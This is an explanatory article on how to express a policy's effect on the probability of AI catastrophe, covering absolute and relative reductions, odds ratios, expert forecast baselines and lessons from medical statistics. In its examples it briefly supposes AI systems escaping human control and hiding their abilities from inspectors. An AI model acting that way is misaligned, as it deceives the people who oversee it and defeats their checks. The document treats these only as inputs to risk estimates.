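# Absolute and relative reductions in the probability of AI catastrophe attributed to policies

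## Background: baseline probabilities and the ways to state a policy's effect

Analysts can state how much a policy would reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe in two main ways. They can give the percentage points of probability that the policy removes, or the fraction of the risk that it removes. The choice matters because people start from very different probabilities of AI catastrophe. If they started from the same probability, it would hardly matter, since each figure could be calculated from the other.

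Suppose two experts agree that a policy, such as a licensing scheme for the largest AI systems, would remove a quarter of the risk of an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) from AI by 2100. One puts the risk at 20% without the scheme and 15% with it, a reduction of 5 percentage points. The other puts it at 0.12% without the scheme and 0.09% with it, a reduction of 0.03 percentage points. The first reduction is about 167 times the second, although both experts think the scheme removes the same share of the risk. The one-quarter reduction is invented, but the starting points of 20% and 0.12% are the median answers of a worried group and a sceptical group that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together to debate the risk.

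### The measures

The *baseline probability* is the probability a person gives to the catastrophe if nobody adopts the policy. Suppose it is 4%, and the same person gives 3% with the policy in force. The *absolute reduction* is the baseline minus the probability with the policy, here 1 percentage point (pp). The *relative reduction* is the absolute reduction divided by the baseline, here 1/4 or 25%. The *risk ratio* is the probability with the policy divided by the baseline, here 3/4 or 0.75. It equals one minus the relative reduction, so either can be calculated from the other.

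In everyday language, "the policy cuts the risk by 1%" could mean an absolute reduction, from 4% to 3%, or a relative one, from 4% to 3.96%. The first reduction is 25 times as large as the second.

The *odds ratio* is calculated like the risk ratio, but with odds, p/(1−p), in place of probabilities. If a policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 4% to 3%, the odds fall from 0.04/0.96 = 0.0417 to 0.03/0.97 = 0.0309, and the odds ratio is 0.742. This is close to the risk ratio of 0.75 because 1−p is close to 1 when p is small. The two measures differ much more at high baselines, so reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio badly misstates a policy's effect for people who think catastrophe is likely. A policy that lowers the probability from 80% to 60% also has a risk ratio of 0.75, but the odds fall from 4 to 1.5, so the odds ratio is 0.375. Conversely, an odds ratio of 0.75 at a baseline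 of 80% lowers the odds from 4 to 3 and the probability to 75%, a relative reduction of only 6.25%.

The *excess-risk reduction* is the share of the added risk from AI that a policy removes. Suppose someone puts the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause at 6% in a world without advanced AI and 10% in a world with it, so AI adds 4 percentage points. A policy that lowers the 10% to 9% removes a tenth of the total risk and a quarter of the excess. Both fractions accurately describe the same reduction of 1 percentage point. The excess measure requires a stated comparison world, because the excess over "no advanced AI" differs from the excess over "slow progress in AI".

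### What a policy does and what its adoption reveals

All of these measures compare the probability of catastrophe with the policy to the probability without it, but "with the policy" can mean two things. A *conditional forecast* is a probability assuming that something happens, such as the probability of a catastrophe if governments adopt the policy. The *causal effect* is how much the policy itself changes the probability. The two differ because a policy's adoption is also evidence about the world.

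Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an American election to show why a conditional probability may not measure a causal effect. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The right answer may be yes even if electing Democrats does not harm the economy, because a bad economy would help them win and then continue into 2027.

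AI policy has the same structure, and conditional forecasts can make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% baseline risk of catastrophe, or safe, with a 2% baseline risk, and that the policy would remove a quarter of the risk in either world. In the dangerous world, a string of accidents frightens governments, and they adopt the policy with a probability of 80%. In the safe world, they adopt it with a probability of 20%. Learning that the policy was adopted therefore raises the probability of being in the dangerous world from 50% to 80%. The risk given adoption is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 1.5% = 12.3%, and the risk given no adoption is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. A forecaster who estimated both correctly would report that catastrophe is more than twice as likely with the policy as without it. Yet adopting the policy in both worlds would lower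 the average risk from 11% to 8.25%.

The bias can also exaggerate a policy's effect. If the safe world is safe partly because it has competent governments that legislate early, the adoption rates might be reversed. The conditional forecasts would then be 16.4% without the policy and 4.2% with it, an apparent reduction of 74% when the actual relative reduction is 25%.

Asking about each world separately fixes the problem in the example, because the answer within either world is a quarter. Specialists at the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar point to Astral Codex Ten, saying that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts with enough background variables held fixed. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 branches, which is too many for a human panel, but an AI forecaster could fill them in at modest cost. At least one company is trying something similar,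 though no study has yet shown how well it works. The Institute's researchers plan to test this with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, where an experimenter can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows. No such check exists for AI catastrophe. A conditional forecast about an AI policy is therefore evidence about the policy's causal effect only to the extent that respondents set aside what they would infer from its adoption.

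### How far apart baselines are

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and revised them during the tournament. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports that the median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 (defined to include reducing the population below 5,000) was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

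The tournament's two groups differed by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction by the end of the century, and by more over shorter periods. Their medians for extinction by 2050 were 0.03% and 1.1%, a factor of 37, and for extinction by 2030 they were 0.0001% and 0.02%, a factor of 200. So groups that disagree moderately about the century may disagree far more about the next few years, when most proposed policies would start to take effect.

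Whose forecasts are counted matters almost as much. The organisers could not reward accuracy for the distant dates, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The fifth of participants who did this best had much lower medians for extinction by 2100, at 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, though only five AI experts were in that group. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and that they are a small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

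*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports a follow-up that tested whether the gap between forecasts existed because people had not heard each other's arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute put 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not through eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The worried group were subject experts suggested by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over the project, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167, and many participants did not attribute even that change to the arguments they had heard.

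The two groups disagreed mainly because they held different views of how the world generally works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has tended to happen to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives. Misunderstanding explains little of the gap, since each side could summarise the other's case well. Expectations about the next few years don't explain much either. The participants searched for "cruxes", questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would shift their views most, and one of the best they found would, in expectation, close about 5% of the gap. Because the groups were small and picked for their disagreement, the 167-fold ratio is not evidence of how common either view is among experts at large. It does show that a gap of this size can remain after weeks of serious engagement.

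The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published by the institute, reports answers for two scenarios. If AI by 2030 is still no more than a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert gives a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

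Those are the panel's current numbers. Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July, dealt with benefits such as longer lives and faster growth (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). In September the institute was still quoting Wave 9 on catastrophe, in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). That post adds the experts' median without any assumption about the pace of progress, 5% by 2100. It also introduced a dashboard of forecasts from four leading AI models on a similar question, with a median of 12.3%.

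| Source | Outcome by 2100 | Lower median | Higher median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction or a population below 5,000 | 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3% (AI experts) | 7.9 |
| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% (superforecasters) | 12% (AI experts) | 5.6 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 collaboration | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 0.12% (sceptical group) | 20% (concerned group) | 167 |
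| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% (experts, slow progress) | 10% (experts, rapid progress) | 5 |

Unlike the other rows, the last row compares the same experts' forecasts under two suppositions about the pace of AI. Its fivefold ratio therefore measures how much their baseline depends on that pace, not how far they disagree with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of all the variation in the panel's forecasts across its questions, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest.

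Medians also hide the extremes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% for an existential catastrophe and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, at effectively zero. Hadshar lists other published estimates beside the tournament's, including James Fodor's 0.0005% for extinction by 2120 and the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by the same date. Ord's estimate is 20,000 times Fodor's, partly because a disaster can destroy that potential without killing everyone.

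Estimates of the probability of catastrophe can depend as much on how the outcome is defined as on forecasters' opinions. In the same LEAP wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, but a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by that date. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion or intangible harm on a civilisational scale. On that definition, and with business as usual, the experts judged 18 of the 24 kinds more than 10% likely to produce a catastrophe within five years. A longer horizon and a broader outcome can also nearly close the gap between sceptics and those concerned about AI risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups about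 the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population or very low well-being along with extinction, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The meaning of a claim that a policy removes "a quarter of the risk" therefore depends on which outcome and time horizon the speaker has in mind.

The same panel's answers show what the choice between total and AI-specific risk does. In the rapid-progress scenario the median expert gave 15% to a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and attributed about 67% of that risk to AI. With slow progress the share was roughly 30%. A policy that removed a quarter of the AI portion and left everything else alone would cut total risk by about 17% in the first case and 7.5% in the second. (The AI portion is not quite the same thing as the risk that AI adds, since AI might also make some other catastrophes less likely.)

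The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these baselines deserve very little trust, at least for making policy. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reposted since, they argue that no validated model or method supports such numbers. They also argue that a government that imposes burdens on people owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's guess. They object to estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction in particular, not to forecasting in general; Narayanan advises LEAP and calls it extremely valuable.

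This argument against basing a policy on one person's baseline is hard to answer. An absolute reduction has the same problem in full, because it is calculated from the baseline. A relative reduction is also a judgement, and nobody has validated those either, but researchers can test parts of it, such as how often an audit catches a dangerous model. They cannot test the baseline in this way because the century happens only once.

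The older baselines may also be out of date. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In a follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 1% to human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The same people's unconditional median for AI extinction had been 0.225%. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6% under the same condition. So a superforecaster who now expects faster progress should probably hold a higher baseline than in 2022. How much higher is unclear, because someone who underestimated the speed of AI progress may still have judged correctly how hard it is to kill everyone.

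These numbers need one more adjustment before they can serve as strict baselines, because none of the respondents assumed that a particular policy would fail to pass. The tournament's and the collaboration's figures are unconditional forecasts, and LEAP's two scenarios fix the pace of AI but leave policy open. Each answer therefore already includes a guess about what governments and companies will do. Some tournament teams argued for low numbers because they thought regulation would succeed, and the two groups in the collaboration disagreed about, among other things, how adequately society would respond to the danger.

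If a forecaster thinks that a policy has probability q of adoption and would remove a share r of the risk, and if adoption carries no other news, then

unconditional forecast = baseline × (1 − q × r).

For the policy in the opening example, with an even chance of adoption, an unconditional probability of 20% implies a baseline of 20%/(1 − 0.125), or 22.9%. That correction is minor, but it is larger for someone whose estimate is low because they expect a strong policy response. A sceptic at 0.12% who is 90% sure that governments will adopt measures that remove 80% of the risk has a baseline of 0.43% without those measures, more than three times the published figure. Some of the gap between the camps' starting estimates may therefore reflect disagreement about policy.

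### Splitting a disagreement in two

The definition of the relative reduction, turned round, gives the identity that connects the two ways of speaking:

absolute reduction = baseline probability × relative reduction, or A = B × r.

For two people, dividing one version of the identity by the other gives A₁/A₂ = (B₁/B₂) × (r₁/r₂). Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log(A₁/A₂) = log(B₁/B₂) + log(r₁/r₂).

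The left side measures two people's disagreement about the absolute effect. The first term on the right measures their disagreement about the baseline, and the second measures their disagreement about the proportional effect. With base-10 logarithms, a value of 1 means their estimates differ by a factor of ten. For the two experts at the start, the equation is 2.22 = 2.22 + 0, so their disagreement about percentage points comes entirely from the baseline, and debating the design of the licensing scheme would not resolve it.

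The terms can also offset each other. If the sceptic at 0.12% believes that the policy would remove half the risk, because the few dangers left are easy to fix, and the worried expert at 20% believes that it would remove only a tenth, the absolute reductions are 0.06 pp and 2 pp. In base-10 logarithms, this 33-fold gap is 1.52, which is 2.22 from the baselines minus 0.70 from the relative reductions. Someone who saw only the answers in percentage points would wrongly conclude that the worried expert thinks better of the policy than the sceptic does.

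For a whole panel the same step applies to variances:

Var(log A) = Var(log B) + Var(log r) + 2 Cov(log B, log r).

Suppose one standard deviation in a panel's baselines is a factor of ten, and one standard deviation in its relative reductions is a factor of two. If the two are unrelated, baselines account for 92% of the variance in absolute reductions on a log scale. The covariance term is negative if people with higher baselines tend to expect smaller relative reductions, and the panel's absolute reductions then vary less than they otherwise would. With a correlation of −0.5, one standard deviation in the absolute reductions shrinks from a factor of 11 to a factor of just under 8. The identity holds whatever r is for each person, so it does not settle whether a policy's proportional effect is the same at every baseline.

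Logarithms need positive numbers, so the split leaves out anyone whose baseline is zero and anyone who expects the policy to have no effect or raise the risk. Those may be the people whose disagreement matters most. Each person's absolute reduction equals their baseline times their relative reduction, but the same is not necessarily true of a group's medians. If three experts have baselines of 1%, 10% and 50% and expect relative reductions of 20%, 50% and 10% respectively, their absolute reductions are 0.2, 5 and 5 pp, with a median of 5 pp. Multiplying the median baseline by the median relative reduction gives 10% × 20%, or 2 pp. An analyst therefore has to compute each respondent's figure before taking the median, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for the share of catastrophic risk that each LEAP respondent attributed to AI.

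The identity also limits the absolute reduction to the size of the baseline, because a relative reduction cannot exceed 100%. For the sceptic at 0.12%, a policy that ended all risk from AI would remove 0.12 pp. For the worried expert at 20%, a policy that removed only 0.6% of the risk would achieve the same absolute reduction. Before agreeing that a policy removes 1 pp, the sceptic would have to raise their baseline to at least 1%, however effective the policy. Similarly, someone who says that a treaty would remove 5 pp implies a baseline of at least 5%, even if they never state one.

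The largest absolute reduction a policy could achieve depends on the date and the scenario as well as on the forecaster. Under the LEAP median forecasts for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, a policy could remove at most 0.08 pp of risk by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and at most 10 pp by 2100 if it is rapid.

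## Whether a policy's proportional effect is the same at every baseline

The opening example stipulates that the licensing scheme removes a quarter of the risk for both experts. With a real policy, an analyst who estimates the effect at one baseline and applies the same fraction to other people's baselines is assuming that the fraction doesn't depend on the baseline. Doctors make the same assumption when they apply a trial's result to a patient whose risk differs from that of the trial's participants. Medical statisticians have argued for decades about which measure of effect stays the same when the baseline changes.

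In medicine, two groups of patients have different risks, but two AI experts hold different beliefs about a single world. Whether a policy's proportional effect carries over from one expert to the other therefore depends on why they disagree. A licensing scheme may look useful to an expert whose baseline is high because she expects many careless developers, but nearly useless to one whose baseline is equally high because he thinks nobody knows how to control advanced AI systems.

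### Three rules for moving an effect to a new baseline

An analyst can hold the absolute reduction (A), the risk ratio (RR) or the odds ratio (OR) constant. If p is the new baseline, the probability with the policy is then:

- p − A, with a constant absolute reduction
- RR × p, with a constant risk ratio
- OR × p / (1 − p + OR × p), with a constant odds ratio

*A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) gives equivalent formulas as part of a longer list of measures. The table applies the formulas to three policies: one that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, one with a risk ratio of 0.75, and one with an odds ratio of 0.75.

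| Baseline | 5 pp removed | Risk ratio 0.75 | Odds ratio 0.75 | Relative reduction with odds ratio 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | impossible | 0.09% | 0.09% | 25.0% |
| 20% | 15% | 15% | 15.8% | 21.1% |
| 50% | 45% | 37.5% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 85% | 67.5% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

At the sceptic's baseline, the two ratios give the same answer to two decimal places. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* says they nearly agree at risks below about 10%. At 10%, they give 7.5% and 7.7%. The choice between them therefore hardly matters for anyone whose baseline is 10% or lower, but someone at 90% would credit the policy with a reduction of 22.5 pp under one ratio and 2.9 pp under the other.

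Who should expect the largest absolute reduction from a policy also depends on the rule. With a constant risk ratio, the absolute reduction keeps growing as the baseline rises. With a constant odds ratio of 0.75, it peaks at 7.2 pp for someone with a baseline of about 54%, then shrinks towards zero as the baseline approaches 100%.

### Counting the living or the dead

For someone who puts the risk at 90%, removing a quarter of the risk would raise the chance of survival from 10% to 32.5%, more than triple. At 99%, Yampolskiy's figure, the chance of survival would rise from 1% to nearly 26%. For the expert at 20%, it would rise from 80% to 85%, a relative increase of only 6.25%.

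At a baseline probability of catastrophe of 20%, "deaths fall by a quarter" and "survival rises by 6.25%" describe the same change, but they imply different changes at other baselines. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 90%, a 6.25% relative rise in survival would lower it to 89.4%, whereas a cut of a quarter would lower it to 67.5%. For someone who puts it at 0.12%, the same relative rise would push the chance of survival above 100%. The results differ because the first change is measured relative to the probability of catastrophe and the second relative to the probability of survival, and one of these is tiny at extreme baselines.

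Choosing to measure relative changes in catastrophe or in survival can reverse a ranking. Suppose a policy lowers one person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 15% and another's from 90% to 80%. The relative cut in catastrophe is larger for the first person, at 25% against 11%, but the relative rise in survival is larger for the second, whose chance of survival doubles. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* documents this problem with data on deaths after COVID-19 and shows that the absolute reduction and the odds ratio avoid it. Researchers often miss the problem. *Race and Mortality Revisited* criticizes studies of racial disparities in cancer for treating relative differences in survival and in mortality as interchangeable, although relative differences in survival tend to shrink, and those in mortality to grow, as more patients survive.

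The Canadian physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps took up the question in a 1958 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. She proposed dividing the effect by the number of people whom the treatment or exposure could have affected, as Huitfeldt (2022) explains in *Mindel C. Sheps*. A polio vaccine can only help people who would otherwise get polio. If it never causes the disease, a relative reduction of 80% means that it protects 80% of the people who would have caught it. The relative rise in the number of people without polio doesn't measure this protection, since most of them were never going to catch it. Smoking can only kill people who would otherwise have lived, so its effect is expressed as the fraction of those people whom it kills.

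*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses Russian roulette as an example of an intervention that does harm. If b is a player's risk of dying from something else during the study, playing once raises the total risk to b + (1 − b)/6. The game multiplies every player's chance of survival by 5/6, so it adds 16.7 percentage points to a healthy player's risk of dying but only 1.7 to that of a player who already has a 90% chance of dying.

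Holding the wrong ratio constant across baselines can cause large errors. In *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues discuss a study that reported a risk ratio of 3.2 for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after a COVID-19 vaccine. A doctor who applied that ratio to a patient with a baseline risk of 1% would conclude that vaccination raises the risk to 3.2%. If the doctor instead applied the study's survival ratio (the ratio of the probabilities of not getting myocarditis), the risk would rise to about 1.0027%, which Huitfeldt and colleagues consider much more realistic.

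On Sheps's reasoning, an analyst should apply the proportional change to the probability of catastrophe when a policy prevents catastrophes, and to the probability of survival when a decision adds danger. Suppose a sceptic thinks that publishing a powerful model's weights would triple the risk of catastrophe, from 0.12% to 0.36%. Tripling the expert's 20% risk would give 60%. Applying the sceptic's proportional reduction in survival instead would give 20.2%, because the release adds only a small danger to worlds that would otherwise have been safe.

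### What has to be true for the fraction to stay the same

Huitfeldt and colleagues turned Sheps's advice into a causal model in which each person either has or lacks a "switch" that determines whether a treatment works on them. Penicillin prevents rheumatic fever in patients whose throat infection comes from a susceptible strain of bacteria, so having such a strain is the switch. The risk ratio is the same in two groups, however much their baseline risks differ, if the drug never causes the fever, susceptible strains are equally common in both groups, and having one is unrelated to a patient's other risks. Each condition has a counterpart in the licensing example.

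For a policy to have the same proportional effect at every baseline, it must never cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, for example by driving developers to countries with laxer rules. Suppose a policy prevents a quarter of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur, but causes one in 0.05% of the worlds that would otherwise be safe. The risk still falls from 20% to about 15% for a worried expert, but rises from 0.12% to 0.14% for a sceptic. It rises for anyone whose baseline is below about 0.2%. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, found a similar pattern when they modelled drugs with both a benefit and a toxic effect. Patients at low risk were worse off with treatment.

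Whatever raises the baseline must not also change how well the scheme works. *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026), which deals with breast cancer drugs, shows how strong the medical version is. The risk ratio must not vary with any characteristic, measured or unmeasured, whose distribution differs between the two populations. For two experts, the corresponding characteristics are all their disagreements about AI. If the worried expert expects AI systems to hide their abilities from inspectors, that belief raises her baseline and also lowers her estimate of what inspections achieve. This is the hardest of the three conditions to believe. The medical remedy is to estimate a separate risk ratio for each subgroup. An interviewer could similarly ask both experts how much the scheme would achieve if AI systems hide their abilities and how much if they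 do not.

The experts must also agree about what share of would-be catastrophes the scheme can prevent. In the example they both say a quarter, but this may be a coincidence. The sceptic may think inspectors would catch a quarter of careless developers, while the worried expert may think a quarter of dangerous systems would be too weak to fool an inspector. If an argument about deceptive AI then raised the sceptic's baseline to 20%, there would be no reason to expect his answer to remain a quarter.

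In medicine, some treatments do reduce risk by the same fraction in patients with different baseline risks. Using published data on drugs for high blood pressure, Colnet and colleagues compare patients whose five-year risk of stroke was 1.5% with patients whose risk was 20%. Treatment cut the risk by 40% in both groups, a reduction of 0.6 percentage points in the first and 8 in the second. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Deeks as convincing evidence that risk ratios are stable for treatments that reduce risk, but they warn that the standard tests detect variation in some measures more easily than in others.

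*Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) compared ways of applying the results of a lung-cancer screening trial to the people in a national health survey. The methods produced closely matching risk ratios. But a method that assumed people with the same recorded characteristics die at the same rate in both populations underestimated six-year mortality by about 7%. Estimates of absolute effects therefore depended on having the right baseline.

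This evidence gives doubtful support for assuming that an AI policy reduces risk by the same fraction at every baseline. It comes from treatments whose outcomes researchers can count, whereas the closest equivalent for AI is the set of risk ratios that expert panels have given, which are opinions. The two experts' baselines also differ by a factor of 167, compared with 13 in the stroke example.

### The case for the absolute reduction and for the odds ratio

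Colnet and colleagues argue that the absolute reduction is often the easiest measure to carry over from one population to another. If a treatment's effect adds to the baseline, a researcher needs to know only the variables that change the effect, and can ignore those that only predict the outcome. The absolute reduction in a whole population is the average of the reductions in its subgroups, weighted by size. Risk ratios can be averaged too, but the researcher must also weight each subgroup by its baseline risk.

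An important limit on this argument for AI is that no policy can remove more than the whole baseline. A reduction of 5 pp may carry over from someone at 20% to someone at 40%, but it can't carry over to someone at 0.12%. Colnet and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the advantage disappears when the effect depends on the baseline, as in Russian roulette. For a treatment that only ever helps, their model supports Sheps's view that the risk ratio is the natural measure within each subgroup.

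Wang and colleagues defend the odds ratio. They assume that the log odds of a bad outcome rise linearly with a bodily state such as blood pressure, and that a drug's effect on that state depends only on the dose. A given dose then changes everyone's log odds equally, and patients at moderate risk get the largest percentage-point reduction in risk. They acknowledge that this result depends strongly on the model, and say that doctors need data on high-risk patients to find out whether the benefit really declines for that group.

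Huitfeldt and colleagues prove a result that counts against the odds ratio. If two groups have different baselines but a treatment works on the same share of people in each, that similarity cannot make their odds ratios equal unless the treatment does nothing. To get equal odds ratios by matching the groups, a researcher would have to match them on every cause of the outcome, and then all the other effect measures would be equal too.

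The odds ratio for a whole population also need not equal the average of the odds ratios in its subgroups. Colnet and colleagues give an invented trial in which the odds ratio is about 0.17 among women and about 0.17 among everyone else, yet 0.26 for the whole population. The same thing can happen when a forecaster is unsure of the baseline. Suppose she thinks baselines of 90% and 10% are equally likely, and that a policy would halve the odds in either case. The risks would fall to 81.8% and 5.3%, so her overall probability would fall from 50% to 43.5%, an odds ratio of 0.77. For another forecaster, who is sure that the baseline is 50%, halving the odds would reduce the probability to 33.3%. Both forecasters state a baseline of 50% and agree that the policy would halve the odds whatever the true baseline is, but the first expects it to reduce the risk by 6.5 pp and the second by 16.7 pp.

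### When a policy blocks one pathway

Huitfeldt and colleagues do not extend their argument for the risk ratio to deaths from all causes, because a treatment rarely prevents deaths from unrelated causes. "AI catastrophe" is a similarly broad outcome. It includes terrorists using AI to design a pathogen as well as AI systems that escape human control, and many policies address only one of these.

If a policy acts on one pathway and leaves the others alone, then

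relative reduction = the pathway's share of the risk × the policy's effectiveness against that pathway.

Suppose both experts think that a rule making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA would prevent a third of AI-assisted biological catastrophes. The sceptic attributes 0.09 of his 0.12 pp (75%) to such catastrophes, so for him the rule removes 25% of the total risk, or 0.03 pp. The worried expert mainly fears loss of control and attributes only 1 of her 20 pp (5%) to them, so for her the rule removes 1.7% of the total, or 0.33 pp. Although they agree about how well screening works, their relative reductions differ by a factor of 15. Their absolute reductions differ by a factor of 11; it would be 167 if their relative reductions were equal.

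A policy aimed at loss of control would have the opposite effect. If it prevented a third of those catastrophes, it would remove 8.3% of the sceptic's risk and 31.7% of the worried expert's. Their absolute reductions, 0.01 pp and 6.3 pp, would differ by a factor of 633, more than their baselines do. Assuming a constant fraction can therefore either understate or overstate a disagreement. An interviewer who asked about each pathway separately would find that the two agree on the policy's effect there, which a question about total risk would conceal.

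The shares are harder to define at high baselines, where one pathway may still lead to catastrophe after a policy has closed another. Suppose two independent pathways each carry a 70% chance of catastrophe, for a total of 91%. Closing one leaves 70%, a relative reduction of 23%, although each pathway seems to account for half the danger. If each carried 0.07%, closing one would cut the total by almost half. A pathway's share in the formula therefore has to mean the fraction of the total risk that would disappear if that pathway alone were closed. For people who think catastrophe is likely by several pathways, those shares add up to less than 100%.

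### Worlds that are safe, saved or lost

The relative reduction can also depend on the baseline when a policy acts on every pathway. Imagine sorting all the ways the future might go into worlds that are safe without the policy, worlds that the policy saves and worlds that are lost regardless. The baseline is the probability of the saved and lost worlds together. The absolute reduction is the probability of the saved worlds, and

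relative reduction = saved / (saved + lost).

The worried expert in the opening example thinks that 80% of worlds are safe, the licensing scheme saves 5%, and 15% are lost regardless, so the relative reduction is 5/20, or 25%. Suppose she reads a paper and concludes that AI systems will be better at deceiving inspectors than she thought, so she moves 20% of all worlds from safe to lost. Her baseline doubles from 20% to 40%. The scheme still saves 5% of worlds, so the absolute reduction stays at 5 pp, but the relative reduction falls to 12.5%. If she had instead come to expect twice as many dangerous systems of the same kinds, the saved worlds would have doubled to 10% and the lost worlds to 30%, and the relative reduction would have stayed at 25%.

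The same distinction matters in a dispute about cancer screening. A trial of 84,585 people in Poland, Norway and Sweden found that an invitation to a colonoscopy lowered the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer from 1.20% to 0.98%, a risk ratio of 0.82. Critics objected that some participants already had cancer when the trial began, so screening could not have prevented it. Piccininni, Didelez and Stensrud (2025), in *Choosing a sensible contrast makes “prevalence bias” irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials*, recalculated the results after excluding various assumed numbers of these existing cases. The risk ratio fell as low as 0.48, but the absolute reduction was 0.22 pp every time. Existing cases add about the same amount to the risk in both arms of a trial, so they cancel out of the difference between the two risks but not out of the ratio.

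This stability of the absolute reduction depends on the outcome being rare, and many worried forecasters do not think catastrophe is rare. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe without the scheme at 90% may believe that 10% of worlds are safe anyway, that the scheme saves another 3%, and that 87% are lost. The relative reduction is then 3.3%, close to what an odds ratio of 0.75 gives at that baseline. As a person's baseline approaches 100%, a policy can still remove a quarter of the risk only if most of the worlds that escape catastrophe do so because of the policy. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain can consistently believe this, but only about an exceptionally powerful policy.

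None of the three rules is right in general. If two people disagree about how often a danger arises but agree about how preventable it is, they will get the same risk ratio for the policy. If they instead disagree about how many worlds end in catastrophe with or without the policy, but agree about how many the policy saves, they will get the same absolute reduction.

### Log odds of survival

Forecasters who disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe can still agree on a policy's odds ratio. Suppose that humanity survives if its total effort exceeds the difficulty of making AI safe, and that a forecaster's uncertainty about the difficulty follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. The probability of survival then rises with effort along an S-shaped curve, and each extra unit of effort multiplies the odds of survival by the same number,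 whatever the starting probability. An optimist and a pessimist whose distributions have different centres but the same spread will therefore agree on a policy's odds ratio.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who thinks humanity has almost no chance of surviving advanced AI, proposed in 2022 that people measure their progress in log odds of survival, or log₂(s/(1 − s)), where s is the probability of survival. An increase of one bit doubles the odds. He called this quantity "dignity", since people who expect to fail can still try to improve their odds. An odds ratio of 0.75 for catastrophe adds 0.42 bits at any baseline. A risk ratio of 0.75 adds more when the baseline risk is higher, with 0.42 bits at 0.12%, 0.50 bits at 20% and 2.1 bits at 90%.

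Bits have advantages for someone who thinks survival is very unlikely. If the probability of survival is 0.1%, a project that doubles the odds adds 0.1 pp, and a second project that doubles them again adds 0.2 pp. The second project gets twice as much credit in percentage points only because it came later, whereas both get one bit. Switching from the odds of survival to the odds of catastrophe also changes only the sign of the measurement. And someone who thinks every available plan will probably fail can use bits to compare the plans without rounding them all to zero.

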